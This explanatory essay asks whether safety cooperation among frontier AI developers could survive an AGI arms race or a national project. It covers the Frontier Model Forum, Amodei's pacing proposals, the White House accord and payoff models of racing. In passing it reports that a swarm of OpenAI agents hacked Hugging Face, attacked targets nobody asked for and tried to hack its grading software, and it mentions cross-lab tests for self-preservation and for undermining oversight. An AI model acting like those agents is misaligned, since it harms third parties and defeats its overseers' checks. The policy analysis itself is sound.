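# How an AGI arms race or a military project could break cooperation among AI developers

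## What AI developers do together, and the ways it can end

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Several companies are trying to build it. The organisations that build the most capable AI models at any given time are called frontier developers, and the best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI unit. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but since 2023 they have also worked together on safety in limited ways. People disagree about whether that cooperation could survive a race between states or a military project to build AGI, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of cooperation.

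Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's 2018 Charter of principles defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to the labour market but leaves open who would measure performance. The vagueness is a practical problem because one of OpenAI's promises depends on somebody being close to AGI. Superintelligence goes further than AGI and means AI well beyond the most capable people.

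In an AGI arms race, states or state-backed developers speed up because each fears that another will get AGI first. This fear distinguishes it from ordinary business rivalry, in which companies hurry because customers will pay. It also differs from the existing contest over military AI, in which armies can compete for years without anyone trying to build AGI. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, began in 2017 as an effort to identify people and objects in drone video.

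A national project is a programme in which a government owns, directs or merges the main efforts to build AGI. People often call this a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but they use the phrase loosely. Stargate, a data-centre venture that OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the investment firm MGX announced in 2025, has drawn the comparison because of its planned spending of $500 billion. Private companies own it, so it is not a national project by this definition.

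Safety cooperation means anything rival developers do together, or on condition that others do it too, to lower the risks of their models. It excludes precautions a company takes for its own reasons, such as delaying its model. Developers can share information about threats and safety methods, test one another's models, sign common public commitments, or slow their research and hold back product releases, listed here roughly from least to most demanding.

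### Sharing information

AI developers cooperate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In June 2026, its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that its members were the four founders, Amazon and Meta (Meserole, 2026). The list includes neither xAI nor any Chinese developer.

In March 2025 all the member firms signed an agreement to share information with each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards); threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Sharing is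 voluntary. The Forum spent about a year working with the companies' lawyers on the agreement's scope and the legal protections it needed.

Companies have since shared some material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and announces a plan to try sharing with frontier companies outside the Forum. It contains no figures and describes no case in which a warning from one firm changed another's release, so it is hard to judge from outside how useful the sharing has been. The legal position also seems to have stayed uncertain, as the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still asking in a May 2026 issue brief for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share.

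By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also sharing information through the Forum to catch Chinese competitors engaged in "adversarial distillation", which means collecting a model's outputs in bulk, against its terms of service, to train another model on them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) attributed this to people familiar with the matter. The sharing is at least as much commercial defence as safety work. But in this case competition with China brought American rivals closer together, so an arms race may not simply dissolve cooperation.

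### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results in separate posts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* lists what they looked for: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI presented the exercise as proof that laboratories can work together on such problems. Anthropic said it aimed to help the field of alignment evaluation mature and to arrive at practices good enough for production use.

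This requires more of a company than passing on a jailbreak, because a direct competitor tests its product and publishes what it finds. Still, the two companies exchanged only findings. An evaluation of this kind leaves each developer free to decide whether and how to act on the results.

### Common public commitments

Joint pledges go back to 2023, when the US government gathered promises from AI companies, including one to have people inside and outside each company attack its models in search of flaws. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended the promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. The promises covered only future models that were more powerful overall than the best that company had already produced.

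At the Bletchley summit in Britain later that year, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The delay did not require an arms race and may have had innocent causes, but it is an early sign of how well developers keep voluntary promises when doing so means handing over an unreleased product.

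The broadest pledge came in May 2024, when sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

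This is a strong form of restraint on paper, but the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leaves a great deal to the signatory. The commitments are voluntary. Each organisation sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. It may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold details that would reveal too much commercial information. The text has no provision for what the others should do if one of them breaks its word.

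Signatories are also to take their home governments' advice on thresholds, as appropriate, and to share details too sensitive to publish with those governments or other trusted bodies. This arrangement is sensible in calm times, but in an arms race Zhipu.ai would be taking advice from the Chinese government and most of the other signatories from the US government, and both governments would have a reason to want the thresholds set high.

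### Holding back speed or release

Before September 2026 there was little joint restraint of this sort. Developers did hold models back, but they did so alone. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, which the research group Epoch AI described in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic was cooperating with organisations that had software to defend. The programme placed no limit on rival developers and did not depend on them being similarly cautious. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general release with added safeguards.

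OpenAI has also acted alone. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of its non-profit parent, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed some training after its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, recounts both episodes. Leading developers did not say they wanted to slow down together until September 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

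An older commitment, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, goes much further. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years, and OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

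OpenAI's promise to stop and assist still exists in writing, but it has little legal force. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a company with a public purpose written into its founding documents), two state attorneys general set conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company must publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use. Delaware's condition was a little stronger, requiring the company to use those principles in carrying out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as a renewal of the promise, but pointed out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

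On 26 April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a new set of principles that left out the Charter's promise to give way to a competitor. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This describes a pause among equals rather than one competitor giving way to another. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, wrote for Euronews that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which goes somewhat further than the evidence supports. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the promise intact, and OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California unless the state consents in writing. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it remained committed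 to the promise and to describe what it had done to prepare, which suggests that OpenAI had not published a procedure.

Even if OpenAI is sincere, it might never have to act on the promise, which applies only when another project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. If several developers are within a few months of each other, each can fairly say that nobody is far enough ahead for the promise to apply, and the race it was supposed to prevent continues.

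### Four ways cooperation can end

The simplest way for cooperation to end is defection, in which one member breaks a shared restraint for private gain while the others keep to it. Suppose two developers agree to hold their next models for three months, but one releases its model in the second month and takes the other's customers. A company can also defect secretly, by keeping its public promise about releases while it continues training a stronger model for internal use. Outsiders would struggle to detect this.

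Governments can also end cooperation by forbidding it, even when every member wants to continue. Under secrecy law, a government could classify a finding about how a model could help with weapons. Export controls could require an American company to get a licence before passing technical details to a foreign one. Competition law is the most immediate worry for a joint slowdown, because an agreement among competitors to delay their products looks a lot like collusion to restrict supply. Some developers and their supporters therefore want an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid.

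A government can weaken cooperation among AI developers without forbidding anything, by favouring one company over another. Desmarais reports that early in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over military use of Anthropic's models. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk (a finding that bars a supplier's products from defence work), and OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon. The favoured company now has a contract to protect and the other has a grievance, so they will find it harder to hold a common position towards the government, even if neither has broken a promise to the other.

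Last, a state project can absorb the cooperating developers. Cooperation between rivals then ends because they are no longer rivals. Researchers who used to send each other carefully vetted reports might share everything within the project, but there would be no outside tester and no company free to refuse. OpenAI's Charter does not limit the "project" that OpenAI would assist to a private company, so a government programme that OpenAI judged safety-conscious could qualify.

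### Why restraint should fail before sharing

Sending a rival the details of a jailbreak takes a developer a few hours of staff time and does it little harm if the rival never returns the favour. Holding back a finished model is riskier, because the developer loses revenue every week and may also lose its place among the leading developers if a competitor does not hold back.

A rough calculation shows how much trust sharing and a slowdown each require. Suppose a developer gives up *c* by keeping its side of a bargain, whatever the others do, and gains *b* only if everyone complies. If it puts the chance of that at *p*, it does better by staying in only while *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. Suppose *b* is 10 for both bargains, and *c* is 1 for sharing and 8 for a slowdown. Sharing then requires *p* to be above 10 per cent and a slowdown requires it to be above 80 per cent, so sharing can survive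 a large drop in trust that would end a slowdown. An arms race makes both harder to sustain, because it raises *c* by making each month of lead more valuable and lowers *p* by making developers more suspicious of each other.

The Frontier Model Forum can do useful work without xAI or any Chinese company, because its six member firms are better informed when they share warnings with each other. But if those six slowed down, the companies outside the forum would be free to catch up.

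Testing and public commitments fall somewhere between. A company gives up almost nothing on the day it signs a pledge like the one in Seoul. The sacrifice comes later, when a model crosses the threshold and the company has to shelve something it has spent heavily to build. A pledge may therefore look reliable for years because no company has yet had to act on it.

The order can also reverse. It depends on how much developers give up to cooperate, and a government may care about other things. Forum members discuss dangerous capabilities, especially in biology and cyberattack, and a state at the start of an arms race would want to classify that kind of knowledge. Secrecy rules could therefore first end the cooperation that requires the least of developers, while a public promise to delay a release would remain legal because it reveals no secrets. If a state project absorbed the developers,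 all their agreements would end at once because the parties would no longer be separate.

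## The view that rival developers can slow down together

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most complete case that developers can slow down together and still compete. He calls this pacing, which means slowing but not stopping the development of frontier models so that safety work can keep up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the research that produces their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable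 swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were too weak then to act coherently on their own or to deceive anyone. Researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Current models do show these behaviors, and he believes another year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

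Rivals might agree to slow down together because much of what a developer loses by holding back is its position relative to the others, which wouldn't change if they all slowed by the same amount. They also share the danger. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had been its own.

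### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the leaders of three rival developers responded that day. At 11 a.m. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its xAI unit, quoted the essay and added "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed about the need to pace frontier AI development. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed to be worked out.

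Amodei committed Anthropic to one measure, letting outside safety testers work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and would have more to share soon, according to his post as reproduced in Reece (2026), *Pacing the frontier*. Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific. None of the four named a rate of progress he would accept or a model he would hold back.

That weekend, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This was a real but limited concession, since by the end of the month OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

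The chief executives also had their own reasons to agree. Midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture.

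Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Grech noted on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position since. The agreement had formed within a few hours and was already less visible once the president objected, although a few days of silence does not mean that either man has withdrawn his support.

### Amodei's three steps

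Amodei's first step is for every frontier developer to take in embedded evaluators, outside safety testers who work inside a company with access like an employee's. He suggested that some could come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. At Anthropic they get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both how it trains its models and the finished models.

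A joint slowdown would need evaluators or something like them, because a developer could otherwise defect in secret. Evaluators make cheating harder to hide, so each company has more reason to believe that the others are complying.

Amodei compared evaluators such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection, because METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run. It can publish its findings, which matters to the extent that customers, staff and legislators react.

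There is some evidence that outside testers will publish awkward findings. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, and in November METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. The finding was uncomfortable for a company that was asking everyone to slow down, though it did not by itself slow development.

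Next, Amodei wants frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law is an obstacle, so he asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would not have to take part. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI could address safety without legislation or an antitrust exemption. He is right about anything a company can do alone, but a shared limit on speed is legally harder. An American waiver would not settle the matter in Europe, where, as Constantin points out, the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

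The last step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei thought the easiest agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected it to be harder to agree on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. He argued that a country gives up little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

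The comparison with arms control works only if each side can check that the other is complying. Inspectors could count missiles, but enforcing a limit on the pace of AI research would require checking what happens inside a company's computers. Amodei acknowledged that verifying compliance would be difficult. He also said the steps need not happen in strict order, so a narrow agreement with China could come before a complete one among American companies.

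### How competition might spread good practice

As well as agreements, Amodei relies on competition, which he thinks can push companies towards safety in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this works in hiring. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and once a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

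If Amodei is right, some restraint could survive an arms race, because companies would still want to attract the same researchers. The mechanism also needs no treaty, waiver or meeting between rivals. But the evidence is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he has an obvious stake in the theory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the hiring effect but suspected that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If so, other companies would get a false idea of how much the practice matters.

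The mechanism also seems better suited to spreading risk reports and testing methods than to spreading delays, which can lose a company customers. Amodei has said that Anthropic accepts such losses. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), when he defended the company's record in October, he said it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. These examples show one company's willingness to accept losses but are not evidence that others followed.

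Amodei also admits that a company in front has more influence over the rest but speeds up the field by being there. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration. He argues that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that its idea of the top is still far from adequate.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. The accord included xAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but no Chinese developer.

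Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and keeps them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
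- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and hears from the internal and external auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

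None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump had rejected the slowdown but was willing to endorse outside evaluators, so Amodei got government backing for a version of his first step but not for slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Basu also noted that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might catch this sort of failure, which is also a reason to doubt that self-policing is enough.

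### What the companies did next

By then OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI acted on its own test results, and its decision did not depend on whether a competitor also held back a model. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

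Anthropic took its main step on 30 November, eleven days after it began trading on the stock market. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

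Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could answer that question.

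Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The usual argument that markets will punish any company that slows down did not hold in this case, though one day's trading proves little, and shareholders may have thought the delay too small to matter.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement slightly. During those two weeks, Anthropic can still use older models for that research and the new model for other work.

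### Rules that would bind everyone

Amodei's second essay is mostly about legislation, which would remove the worry that a careful company loses out to a careless one. He proposed five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risk. Every frontier developer would have to let embedded evaluators work inside the company. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's experiment, before its developer could use it to improve later ones. The government would block models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

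Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic had earlier seemed less willing to leave states that freedom. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing.

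By early December members of Congress had made three main proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to pacing AI development, because it would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

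None of these is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. That improves the chances of a vote, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override him. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, but in September Amodei estimated that the danger from a more capable swarm was six to twelve months away. For at least the next year, pacing would depend largely on what companies do voluntarily.

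### How much time the voluntary steps buy

The most damaging criticism of those voluntary steps is that they may gain very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who published the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, added that the model probably understates the delay slightly.

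Delaying its next large training run by six weeks sets Anthropic back only a few days because its other research continues. Staff can still test ideas on smaller models, improve their methods and use existing AI systems to help, so the company knows more by the time the run starts.

The group's estimates for waiting periods are larger:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
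|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027, for every model improvement | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on a model of a process that nobody has observed from start to finish. Lifland considers the 14-day wait useful, partly as practice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much more critical. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After the second essay, he decided that 85 would have been fairer than 50.

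Anthropic can partly answer this objection. It said it wanted the six weeks mainly to improve security and alignment, and it could do both even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. For example, a model that is harder to steal is safer whenever it appears. But Amodei's larger argument was that safety research needs more time, and a delay of a few days is much shorter than the year or two he asked for.

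### Which steps depend on rivals

Most of the steps companies have taken since September were unilateral. OpenAI shelved its model alone, and Anthropic chose its training delay and its 14-day wait without asking for anything in return. These steps are not safety cooperation, but they may make it easier by showing rivals that a company will accept some loss. Altman and Amodei made separate evaluator pledges. Altman made his in response to Amodei's, but neither man said that his company would withdraw if the other did.

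The accord is the developers' only joint commitment, and it covers controls, audits and meetings. They have not yet agreed on a common speed limit, so an arms race cannot break one. It could still prevent such an agreement or frighten companies into dropping their separate precautions.

The steps that would gain the most time depend on rivals taking them too. A 60-to-90-day wait would put a company at a serious disadvantage if its competitors did not wait too, so Amodei wants the law to require it. Even a law would bind only companies under its jurisdiction. He accepts that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, which he estimates is rarely more than six to twelve months. By those figures, American companies could slow down by a year at most, the low end of the "year or two" he hopes for, and that would use up the whole lead.

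He would therefore keep tight controls on exports of advanced technology to China, to slow its developers while the United States seeks an agreement with them. Lifland has a similar view of the lead but concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead could cover. He would have American companies pause AI research as soon as possible to show that they are serious. They would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then develop AI as slowly as they could without losing.

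## The view that a government race to AGI would destroy cooperation

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long a slowdown must last, but both expect companies to go on running the development of AI. A national project could take it out of their hands. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, called that model a strategic mistake. They and other researchers have supplied the parts of an argument that a project aimed at winning would wreck cooperation, both between countries and between developers:

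1. The first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest.
2. Its rivals see this coming and try to sabotage the project, steal its work or finish first.
3. The project protects itself by working in secret, shutting out people it cannot trust and hurrying.
4. Researchers can no longer share findings, test rivals' models or wait for one another.

These papers are mostly about states, so much of what follows about developers is an inference from their claims about secrecy and speed. They also differ on whether the winner could dominate.

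### Why rivals would try to stop the project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that countries have reason to act before a rival completes its AGI project, rather than wait for it to finish. If the rival lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, everyone else would be at its mercy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's head of AI.

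"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly serious attacks, starting with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or blackmailed insiders spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants follow, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

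They think the standoff already exists, because AI projects are hard to protect. A government could spy on most AI companies with just one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone. A government could bury its own data centres to shield them from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that fear of sabotage will deter both sides from trying for a monopoly and eventually lead them to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is keeping to its limits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see some promise in this but also ways it could go badly wrong. If projects become good at keeping out hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left. A country might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed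 its rival was training a dangerous model there.

The threat would affect researchers long before anyone attacked. A laboratory that expects insiders to be blackmailed has to treat visitors, new recruits and staff with family abroad as possible security risks. Embedded evaluators would be an obvious worry because they have access like an employee's, which a foreign intelligence service would want.

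### What would change for researchers

Hendrycks and colleagues picture the project as a compound in the American desert, and the government has diverted the country's AI chips to it. Many of the researchers it would need are Chinese nationals, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. Many of their colleagues would also struggle to get a security clearance. Expelling the Chinese nationals would send their expertise abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that heavy surveillance and computers cut off from outside networks could put off even top researchers who were cleared.

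A closed project would damage cooperation even if no agreement formally ended, because its researchers would gradually lose their contacts at other laboratories. Researchers who have worked in several places know whom to call when they find something alarming. In mid-2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that people still moved freely between leading laboratories and between countries, and took this as one sign that no AGI race had begun.

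Staff on a government AGI project would also need permission to use the contacts they still had at other developers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race gives countries a reason to hide research ideas that competitors could copy. That would include safety research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Once the government had classified a finding, an engineer who warned a competitor about it could be committing a crime.

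Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, are more concerned that secrecy would damage public trust. They compare AI with nuclear power, which by their count has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust because people associated it with weapons and feared radiation. They expect people to be just as suspicious of AI that the military builds in secret. A classified project would also stop outside testers such as METR from publishing their findings, and publishing is their main source of influence.

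A company can postpone a launch if a safety test goes badly, but a government project that exists to beat China has to finish before China does. It would therefore tend to base its timetable on intelligence about Chinese progress, which would probably be poor. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are frequently wrong. An agency that can't tell whether a rival is three or twelve months from AGI has a strong reason to plan for three months.

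Faster development would make the remaining safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before another replaces it. Much of this research also consists of testing models for dangerous behaviour, but a bad test result, like a warning from another laboratory, achieves little if nobody can stop development in response.

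### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the main reasons for racing but argue that they are also reasons not to race. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. The United States would gain little by going first if China could steal the project's work, and China would have a reason to attack if it couldn't.

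They consider three ways out:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. But a project of this size would be visible in its energy use, building work and supply chains.
- China might hold off because it expected to win. But that would require a very close race, in which neither side had time to spare for safety.

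A project that escaped attack would still carry serious risks. A decisive advantage would most likely come from a sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to learn to control the system. The few people in control of the system would also have an enormous advantage over other Americans, which could end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If the other country holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a treaty could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

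Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that make racing look sensible and revise them in stages. Each number is what one country gets:

| Assumptions | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring complete dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
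| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

On the advocates' numbers, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. After all the revisions, it should race only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is less than one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean their numbers to show only which outcomes a country prefers, so these thresholds are not forecasts. They also do not estimate how likely governments are to succeed in cooperating, which the rise from 3 to 5 depends on.

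None of this applies directly to companies. A government may accept a treaty because it fears a war, but AI companies do not expect military attacks from each other. Once a national project began, the companies inside it would also no longer decide whether to race.

### Does the winner take everything?

The weakest part of the case is the idea that being first brings lasting dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need a huge lead to dominate its rivals. If AI advances through many levels of capability, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because a rival that fell behind could steal the leading model. They put AI companies at about two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level would stop the best-resourced state hackers.

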